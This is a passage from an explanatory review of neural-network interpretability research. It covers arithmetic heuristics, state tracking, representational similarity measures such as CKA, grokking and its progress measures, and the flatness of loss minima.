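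A test on the board game Othello suggested that such models learn only what they need to predict the legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the random-walk taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar internal representations. Since that model also has an accurate map, the grouping alone doesn't show that a world model is missing.

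In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated random code, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the inputs to stop errors from building up. They then tested which quantities they could calculate from the network's internal activity with a linear formula.

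What the network encoded best depended on how many past positions it received. With two positions, its activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) and the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, it encoded the shape better (0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The first network resembles Newton's method of calculating forces, and the second resembles Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse.

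The ellipse-fitting network made more accurate predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater resistance to noise. Choosing between the two networks by prediction error would select the one that does not encode the precise force. Its rule would fail for a planet pulled by two stars, where the force law still applies. Testing on orbits around a single sun could not reveal this limit, because those orbits are ellipses. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to generalise better to unfamiliar systems, but this is a conjecture. They also did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so a network that encodes the force may still not use it in new tasks.

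### Arithmetic from many heuristics

A network can also combine many incomplete rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four pretrained language models answer problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance.

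Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern, and many directly raise the probability of answers that fit it. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. An automatic check matched 91% of the neurons to at least one such pattern, or heuristic.

A few heuristics can together determine an exact answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one heuristic favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and adding the third leaves only 158, the correct answer.

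To test whether the heuristics produce the answers, Nikankin and colleagues disabled them. Removing one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and the remaining types still produced many correct answers. Removing the neurons for several types that applied to a problem lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of unrelated neurons. The model had no shortage of relevant heuristics for the problems it got wrong, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker than on problems it got right.

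They also examined saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of training. The heuristics accumulated gradually and explained most of the arithmetic performance at every stage examined, so there was no sign of a later switch to a general procedure. These models treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn a procedure closer to written addition.

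The heuristics are partly shared across problem formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for symbols, word problems and computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity already largely carries the answer, so the result shows that the formats share a final step but is weaker evidence about why the failed attempts went wrong.

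*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model, so evidence of heuristics doesn't rule out other methods.

### Two ways to track a changing state

Some tasks require a model to track every change in a sequence. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give the order after each one. They compared the networks' internal activity with what several possible algorithms would produce, and found that two of the algorithms matched.

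The associative algorithm combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so seven rounds cover up to 128 rearrangements. The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of two-object swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. A second, less reliable computation then chooses among the rest. In networks that use this algorithm, the researchers could read the parity from early layers.

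Li, Guo and Andreas found that changing only the order of the training examples could change whether a network learned the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. Networks of both types were accurate up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and then failed abruptly. Those with the associative algorithm tended to remain accurate on longer sequences and to reach a lower loss, so the loss gave some indication of the mechanism. Networks first trained on parity alone went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm.

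Transformers can also learn to give only part of the answer. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers to track the order of four objects through a series of rearrangements, using only the twelve orders that an even number of swaps can produce. These orders fall into three classes of four, and finding the right class requires knowing which rearrangements occurred but not in what order. From the 17th rearrangement onwards, one transformer chose the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact order only 24.98% of the time, as if it were guessing among the four orders in the class. In a harder version with all 24 orders, five million training updates extended accurate tracking only to the ninth rearrangement.

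This partial rule can be detected from the loss. Guessing among four equally likely answers gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, while a perfect tracker would have a loss of zero. The rule would be harder to detect in ordinary text, whose entropy is unknown.

Networks that all have perfect accuracy at the training length can still perform differently on longer inputs, as *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports for a parity task. In a separate test with 256 swaps of five objects, one version of the recurrent design gave the correct final order 97.3% of the time. A standard transformer did so 0.85% of the time, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible orders.

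### When a collection of heuristics is enough

A collection of heuristics can work as well as a general rule if it covers every case the model will receive. This is probably true of legal moves in Othello. Whether a player may use a square depends on the straight lines of discs leading away from it, and there are at most eight of these, none longer than seven squares. A finite list of local patterns can therefore decide every case. Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics would be sufficient here and cite evidence that an Othello model uses many of them.

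How much of a game's rules a model learns depends on its training data. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues compared an Othello model trained on synthetic games with one trained on championship games. Both did well on the usual check for legal moves. The model trained on synthetic games also passed the compression and distinction tests and played almost perfectly when the researchers forced unusual moves. The championship model failed both tests, and its play broke down as soon as unusual moves were forced. Championship players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, so their games may leave a model untrained on many patterns.

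Arithmetic is harder to cover with a finite collection of patterns. Such a collection could in principle handle all one million pairs of numbers below 1,000, although Llama 3's still makes mistakes. No fixed list of patterns for whole numbers can handle additions of any length, because that requires a procedure the network can repeat, such as adding one column of digits and carrying to the next.

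For state tracking, a method that doesn't work step by step can still be exact up to a certain length. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) summarises a proof that transformers can simulate any system with finitely many states if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. For some systems, a fixed number of layers is enough if the network is wide enough. The associative algorithm needs the logarithmic growth, and it gives the same answers as a step-by-step rule up to the length its layers can handle.

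Training can produce look-ahead as well as heuristics. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela internally represents good future moves and relies on them in some positions.

Whether a partial rule is adequate also depends on how much the inputs it meets in use differ from the training data. The taxi model trained on shortest routes produced valid directions for 99% of trips when it chose every turn itself. When Vafa and colleagues gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the figure fell to 69%. The model trained on random walks stayed at 99%.

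## The same outputs from different internal representations

A partial rule gives a wrong answer on some input, so a suitable test can expose it. But two networks can differ internally while giving the same answer to every input, and then no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

### Symmetries, algorithms and behaviour

Some differences between networks come from symmetries, which are changes inside a network that don't affect its outputs. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights but doesn't change the computation. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader symmetry in networks whose last step multiplies a representation h by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix V, replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹ leaves every output the same.

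Reordering neurons does not affect further training, because gradient descent makes the same changes to each neuron in its new position. Rescaling weights can affect it, as in the two versions of the network that computes a × b × x.

Networks can also reach the same outputs by different algorithms. For example, a network could process nested brackets by counting them or by deleting pairs, and no reordering or rescaling turns one procedure into the other.

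Other networks match on the validation data but behave differently on other data, as the 100 copies of BERT did on HANS. Behavioural tests can detect only this kind of difference. A researcher who finds that two networks differ in weights or internal activity still has to work out whether the difference reflects a symmetry, a different algorithm or different behaviour on other data.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

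Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley compared two networks small enough for their entire behaviour to fit in one picture. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws an image, which therefore records its output for every input it was built to handle. The comparison had five steps:

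1. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, each drawn by its own network, and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced offspring by changing weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Nobody set a target, but over many generations visitors arrived at a skull.
2. The researchers rewrote the skull network as a standard layered network that performs the same computation.
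3. They gave a second network the same layered design and random weights, then trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the colour of every pixel. Its skull looks identical to the first.
4. They turned each neuron into an image by colouring every pixel according to the neuron's activity there.
5. They varied one weight at a time and redrew the output.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct neuron images. In the trained network, the neuron images are an irregular patchwork, and left-right symmetry appears only at the output.

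The weight sweeps differed just as much. Changing one weight in the evolved network opened or closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture without producing a recognisable change. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to display, aiming for examples that were favourable to each network but still representative, and published the full set. The judgement that one set of changes is more meaningful is largely visual.

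"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network encodes one regularity, such as the symmetry of the skull image, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others that should be independent. A unified factored representation encodes each regularity once, reuses it, and keeps independent features apart.

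A well-organised representation could look disordered if each meaningful feature were spread over many neurons. To check for this, the researchers examined combinations of neurons instead of single neurons, and moved all the weights together in random directions. The contrast remained, so a simple symmetry is unlikely to explain it.

### What the skull comparison supports

The two networks give effectively the same output at every pixel, so their internal difference can matter only if someone alters or extends the network, for example by training it to draw a different face. Kumar and colleagues expect the fractured network to be harder to build on, since small changes to its weights break the skull's regularities. The sweeps support this only indirectly, because they change one weight at a time. Gradient descent changes many weights at once, in a direction that lowers the loss, and might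 avoid those distortions.

The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Picbreeder's networks were selected by humans, grew from small beginnings and had no fixed target, and the trained network differed in all three respects. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lack of a target matters most. They cite an earlier experiment that used NEAT to evolve networks towards specific Picbreeder images, which produced networks with far more neurons and connections than the originals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images. The skull network it examined was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but nothing in it cleanly controlled features such as the mouth or eyes.

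Gradient descent doesn't always produce a fractured representation. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that it can find well-organised solutions to such image tasks within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead. They trained a second network to compress each neuron's image to two numbers and then reconstruct it. The main network's loss became

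L = L(task) + λ × (reconstruction error)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Irregular patterns are hard to compress, so they raise the loss. On a Picbreeder butterfly, networks trained with and without the penalty drew nearly identical pictures, but the neuron images were much more regular with it.

To test whether such a penalty affects learning, Sheppard and colleagues also trained small transformers on division modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they generalise. With both the penalty and weight decay, which keeps weights small, the median run reached 99% validation accuracy in about a twelfth of the steps needed with weight decay alone. This is more direct evidence that internal organisation affects learning. However, the penalty may help mainly by discouraging memorisation, and the researchers chose its settings for the butterfly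 by trial and error.

The extension to large language models is a conjecture, which Kumar and colleagues support mainly by analogy and with examples of uneven behaviour. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. Separate routines for different objects would explain this, but so would other faults. Later models no longer make the mistake, but that doesn't settle how they are organised internally, because the skull networks show that correct outputs are compatible with both kinds of organisation.

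Evidence from inside language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite the arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. But Naganna and colleagues found neurons that are shared across problem formats, which suggests that the models' arithmetic is not completely split by context.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is simple enough that researchers can write down competing algorithms for it exactly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The networks they analysed in detail place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face.

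Adding 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock illustrates the two algorithms. The clock algorithm adds their angles, 300° and 90°, to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers, which lies at 15° as seen from the centre. Doubling that angle also gives 30°. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line, or the pair of thin pizza slices around it.

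For inputs a and b, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w = 2πk/59, and the whole number k sets how the numbers are spaced around the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer. The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. Networks reduce this problem by combining several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

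The clock algorithm must multiply the two inputs' coordinates. Transformers can do this with attention, the mechanism that controls how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed. Small changes to a and b had almost the same effect on the fixed-attention network's output (99% similarity, against 33% in the standard one), as the pizza formula predicts. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

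They then varied the strength of attention across many runs. Among networks with circular representations and 100% validation accuracy, those with weak attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention the clock. Their losses can still differ, because a pizza network's predictions are less confident when the two input numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle.

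Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks are much more alike than they had seemed. They grouped the neurons that use the same spacing k and plotted each group's activity over every pair of inputs. In Zhong and colleagues' published clock network, the plotted first-layer group formed a flat disc, as in the pizza network. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of its variation. The disc is the set of midpoints that the pizza algorithm uses.

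They also trained hundreds of new networks. With either type of attention, neurons usually responded most strongly when a and b were equal or close, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. A third design, which receives the two numbers' codes side by side instead of added together, produced a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They place the torus in the same family because it can be flattened into the disc.

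*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes clock and pizza networks as both using an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons gives higher scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and several groups combined single out one answer.

These results make the clock and pizza networks weaker evidence that equally accurate networks can use unrelated algorithms. But the two networks still respond differently to their inputs, as Zhong and colleagues measured. Whether the networks use the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. The associative and parity-associative transformers more clearly use different algorithms, although their losses also tended to differ.

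### Measuring the similarity of representations

If capable networks usually arrive at similar representations, we might still infer a good deal about a network's structure from a low loss. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable. They reported this even between models trained on images and models trained on text. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the name refers to the idea that every sufficiently capable model learns to approximate the same underlying reality.

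Neurons in different networks don't correspond to each other, so researchers compare how each network arranges the same n inputs. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use images and their captions. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

1. For each network, make a table K whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of its representations of inputs i and j. This measures how similar the network makes the two inputs.
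2. Centre the table by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back the overall average. Call the centred tables A and B.
3. Calculate

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The result is between 0 and 1, and equals 1 if the centred tables are proportional.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is less demanding. For each input, it finds the k closest other inputs in each network, then averages the share that the two lists have in common. The measures respond differently to changes in a representation:

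| Change to one network's representation | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons or rotating the whole representation | No effect | No effect |
| Multiplying all activity by the same number | No effect | No effect |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Can lower it | Can lower it |
| Changing distances but not their order | Can lower it | No effect |

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a low CKA. Suppose a representation varies equally in two independent directions. Multiplying one direction by 10 and having the next layer divide it by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged, but CKA between the old and new representations is only 0.71. Shi and colleagues proved that such differences arise in a simple linear network trained in very small steps. Two runs that start from independent random weights and reach the lowest possible loss almost surely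 have a CKA below 1. Weight decay removes this gap, but more data does not.

### Which kinds of similarity increase with capability

CKA can also be high by chance. Shi and colleagues give a formula for its average when the inputs of one network are randomly re-paired with those of the other. If both representations spread evenly over 500 dimensions, the average CKA for 1,024 inputs is about 0.49. With the same random re-pairing, the average overlap between sets of ten nearest neighbours is only about 0.01.

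Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons similarity scores could rise with model size even if the representations don't become more alike. Larger models usually have wider layers, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, so a deeper model has more chances of a high score.

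To correct for both, they randomly re-paired the inputs many times and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Let τ be the score that random pairings exceed only about 5% of the time. A measured score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

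*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper used a global measure that ignores exact distances, the share of links common to two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share generally rose with model size even after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

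You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two models. With the penalty set so that a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to about two fifths, neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. A stricter test always lowers the scores, but their increase with model size also weakened. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between inputs.

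Shi and colleagues cast doubt on the global part of this conclusion. They point out that every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly duplicates a local measure. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but showed no established trend with size.

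Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration disproved global convergence. Random re-pairings tend to have their highest CKA in the layers with the most effective dimensions, which may not be the layers that really match best. If the chance level set by these re-pairings grows faster than the measured score, calibration can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 language models, it turned a positive trend of 0.68 into a negative one of −0.85. When they calibrated CKA at the middle or last layer instead, its trend with language-model size kept its direction. The evidence that models agree on near neighbours is therefore fairly consistent, but global convergence remains an open question.

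Similarity between trained models can also come from their shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that randomly initialised models had more similar representations than trained ones. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in how the models processed inputs and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

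### Inferring structure from loss

The 204 pairs include models that differ widely in size and capability, so even a strong trend towards similarity among them would be only weak evidence about two models with nearly the same loss. Validation accuracy likewise could not be used to rank the closely matched copies of BERT.

Agreement on near neighbours also doesn't establish that two networks perform the same computation, because they may treat the same inputs as similar but process them differently afterwards. Landau and Keren make a related point about meaning. If a pattern of activity occurs for dogs and also for horses in poor light, neither the correlation alone nor finding the same pattern in a second model establishes whether the pattern represents dogs. They argue that researchers also need to find out how later parts of the network use the pattern.

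*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers models that turn a final representation into probabilities for a set of labels. If two such models have final representations of the same dimension, give exactly the same probabilities and meet a condition on the diversity of their outputs, their final representations are the same up to an invertible linear map. This result doesn't cover the earlier layers, which is where the two skull networks differ.

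Nearly equal outputs guarantee much less about representations than equal outputs do. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that models arbitrarily close to the best possible likelihood, and so to the lowest loss, can have entirely dissimilar representations. This is partly because the loss is insensitive to very small probabilities. Suppose two models both give the correct label a probability of 99.9%, but one gives two wrong labels 0.09% and 0.01%, and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence between the models is less than 0.002 nats, although their probabilities for each wrong label differ by a factor of nine.

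The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that training usually produces them. The same work found dissimilar representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well. On synthetic data, however, wider networks had more similar representations, so a network's design and loss together may predict its structure better than loss alone.

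## Internal changes that the loss curve hides

Two networks with the same loss can differ internally, and so can one network at two points in training. The loss may stay almost constant for thousands of steps while a new circuit forms. The best-documented example is grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97. They trained each network on a random half of the equations and tested it on the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations. Training accuracy was close to 100% within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy hardly improved for the first 100,000 and approached 100% only after nearly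 a million.

Meanwhile, the validation loss rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000, then began to fall again. The common rule of stopping training when the validation loss starts to rise would have ended this run after a few hundred steps.

The delay before generalisation depends on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. With 25–30% of the table of combinations available for training, each 1% reduction in data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much more data, the training and validation curves stayed close together.

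Grokking also depends on the size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. They found that as the overall size of the weights increases, the training loss typically falls and then stays low, while the validation loss falls and then rises again. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalise only after its weights have shrunk. Grokking results from particular training conditions, so not every network goes through it.

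### Tracking a circuit as it forms

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a network during the delay before it generalises. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Validation accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

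The finished network scores each candidate answer by applying approximately the clock formula to five circles with different spacings and taking a weighted sum of the results. A single circle would separate the answers poorly, because the correct answer would score 1 and the next-best answer 0.998. Combining circles separates them better because different answers come close to the correct one on each circle. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output, and found that the loss rose when they removed any one circle's contribution and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five circles' contributions.

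They then defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour. The restricted loss keeps only the five circles' contributions to the output, so it falls as the general circuit becomes able to produce correct answers by itself. The excluded loss removes those contributions and uses only training examples, so it stays low while the network can answer those examples from memory.

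| Phase | Epochs | Validation loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

During circuit formation, training and validation loss are both flat, although the network is replacing memorised answers with a general method. Validation loss drops only during cleanup, when training removes the memorised answers.

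Weight decay probably drives the change. It continues to shrink the weights after the training loss has almost reached zero, and the general circuit can work with smaller weights than memorisation can. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Power and colleagues' division network grokked without weight decay, possibly because the noise from training on small batches had a similar effect.

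*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a related explanation by Varma and colleagues. In their account, memorising and general circuits compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example, but a general circuit does not, so the general circuit is more efficient only if there is enough data. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise if training continued on a smaller dataset, and they confirmed this.

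Progress measures of this kind are good evidence that the circuit formed before the validation loss fell, but nobody could have used them to predict the fall in a new task. Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted loss only after finding the five circles in the finished network. The review notes that researchers usually derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The sum of the squared weights can be calculated at any time, but it doesn't identify what is forming.

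### Delayed generalisation in language-model pretraining

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have no long period of perfect training accuracy. Researchers therefore had to adapt the definition of grokking.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested language models on pairs of sentences such as "The mushroom went bad" and "The mushroom gone bad". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The researchers divided the pairs by whether the key phrase from either sentence, such as "the mushroom went", appeared word for word in the training text.

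Three 60-million-parameter models were trained for 2,000 steps. On five grammatical constructions, the models usually reached 80% accuracy on pairs with familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the other pairs. For each construction, in at least two of the models, this lag was longer than in almost all of 1,000 random divisions of the pairs into groups of the same sizes. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so it did not show when the models learned each construction.

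The models' internal activity changed over the same period. Muckatira and colleagues subtracted a model's activity on each ungrammatical sentence from its activity on the matching grammatical sentence. For most constructions, the average difference across familiar pairs became more accurate for identifying the grammatical sentence in unfamiliar pairs. A few attention heads also began to draw more information from the word that determines the correct form, such as the subject of a verb.

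This is weaker evidence of a switch from memorising to using a rule than the arithmetic experiments provide. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which models learn earlier, and random divisions do not control for this. The researchers also chose the five constructions from a collection of 67, partly because the models learned them within the 2,000 steps.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMoE. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For each training text, the researchers listed the experts that the model used most in every layer. They then counted the edits needed to turn one text's list into another's.

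These lists kept becoming more alike, except in the last layer, after the loss on a group of texts had settled at a low value. Accuracy on related benchmarks improved over the same period. Across four subject areas, the correlation between accuracy and the distance between lists ranged from −0.93 to −0.98, while the correlation between accuracy and validation loss ranged from −0.58 to 0.55.

Li and colleagues conclude that the lists are a better guide to generalisation than loss, but their comparison has several weaknesses. They sampled only ten checkpoints and used only those from after accuracy began its sustained rise. With so few points, almost any quantity that changes steadily would correlate strongly with accuracy. Their validation texts also came from different collections than the training texts, so the comparison did not test in-distribution validation loss. Muckatira and colleagues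 add that the checkpoints were fine-tuned before testing, which makes it unclear how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

### Splitting the loss by direction and example

Nanda et al. and Muckatira et al. decided in advance which skill to follow. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for sudden changes without choosing the skills first. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), splits each change in loss both by example and by direction in weight space, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to the weights.

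1. Choose a set of perpendicular directions. The researchers used those in which the loss curved most strongly at successive checkpoints.
2. For each example and direction, multiply the slope of the example's loss along that direction by the distance the weights moved along it. Then add a correction for curvature.
3. Add up these contributions over time, which gives a separate curve for each example and direction.
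4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

Leaving out the correction, the change in an example's loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ Σ (slope along direction b) × (movement along direction b)

If an example's loss has slopes of −2 and 1 along two directions in weight space, and training moves the weights by 0.1 along the first and 0.2 along the second, the two movements change the loss by −0.2 and +0.2. These changes cancel, so the example's loss stays the same even though training has changed the network in two ways that affect it.

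Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require a carry from the column to the right. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position but not by whether they needed a carry. Digits that needed a carry made up at most 51% of any group, compared with up to 97% with POLCA.

POLCA forms groups separately for each direction, so it has more chances to produce one extreme group. The 90% share of carries in a group from the second direction alone may be a fairer figure. About 36% of the POLCA groups changed most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

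The researchers then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They kept 26 directions along which the average loss fell, and 22 of these had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss for one kind of noun phrase fell when the loss for a similar kind rose, and vice versa, so the changes would largely cancel in an average over both.

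These results suggest that several sudden changes can add up to a smooth curve even for a single token. They are weaker evidence about circuits, because examples that improve at the same time don't necessarily depend on the same part of the network. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models.

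### Curvature and flatness

The curvature that POLCA uses can also be studied directly. Imagine the loss as the height of a surface, with one horizontal dimension for each weight. Training moves downhill and may end in a minimum, where every small change to the weights leaves the loss the same or raises it. The Hessian describes how the surface curves there. It is the table of second derivatives

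Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L / ∂wᵢ∂wⱼ

and a small change δ to the weights at a minimum raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total curvature over all directions. A minimum is flat if these numbers are small and sharp if they are large.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, illustrate the difference with a standard test function of two variables:

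f(x, y) = (x² + y − 11)² + (x + y² − 7)²

Himmelblau's function has four minima, all with a value of exactly zero. At one of them, the Hessian has a trace of 108 and a largest eigenvalue of 82. At another, the trace is 205 and the largest eigenvalue is 134. A move of 0.1 in the steepest direction raises the function by about 0.41 at the first and 0.67 at the second, so equally good solutions can differ in sharpness.

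Many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better. One argument is that a flat minimum does not require precise weights, so it takes less information to describe and is in this sense simpler. Experiments have often found that flatness correlates with better generalisation.

Dinh and colleagues raised a basic objection in 2017, which is that rescaling the weights can make a minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the network's function. The network that computes a × b × x shows how. If the correct output is x and the inputs have an average square of 1, half the mean squared error is

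L = ½(ab − 1)²

At any minimum, the trace of the Hessian is a² + b², which also determines how much a training step changes the output. The trace is 2 when a = b = 1 and about 100 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, although both versions generalise identically, in and out of distribution.

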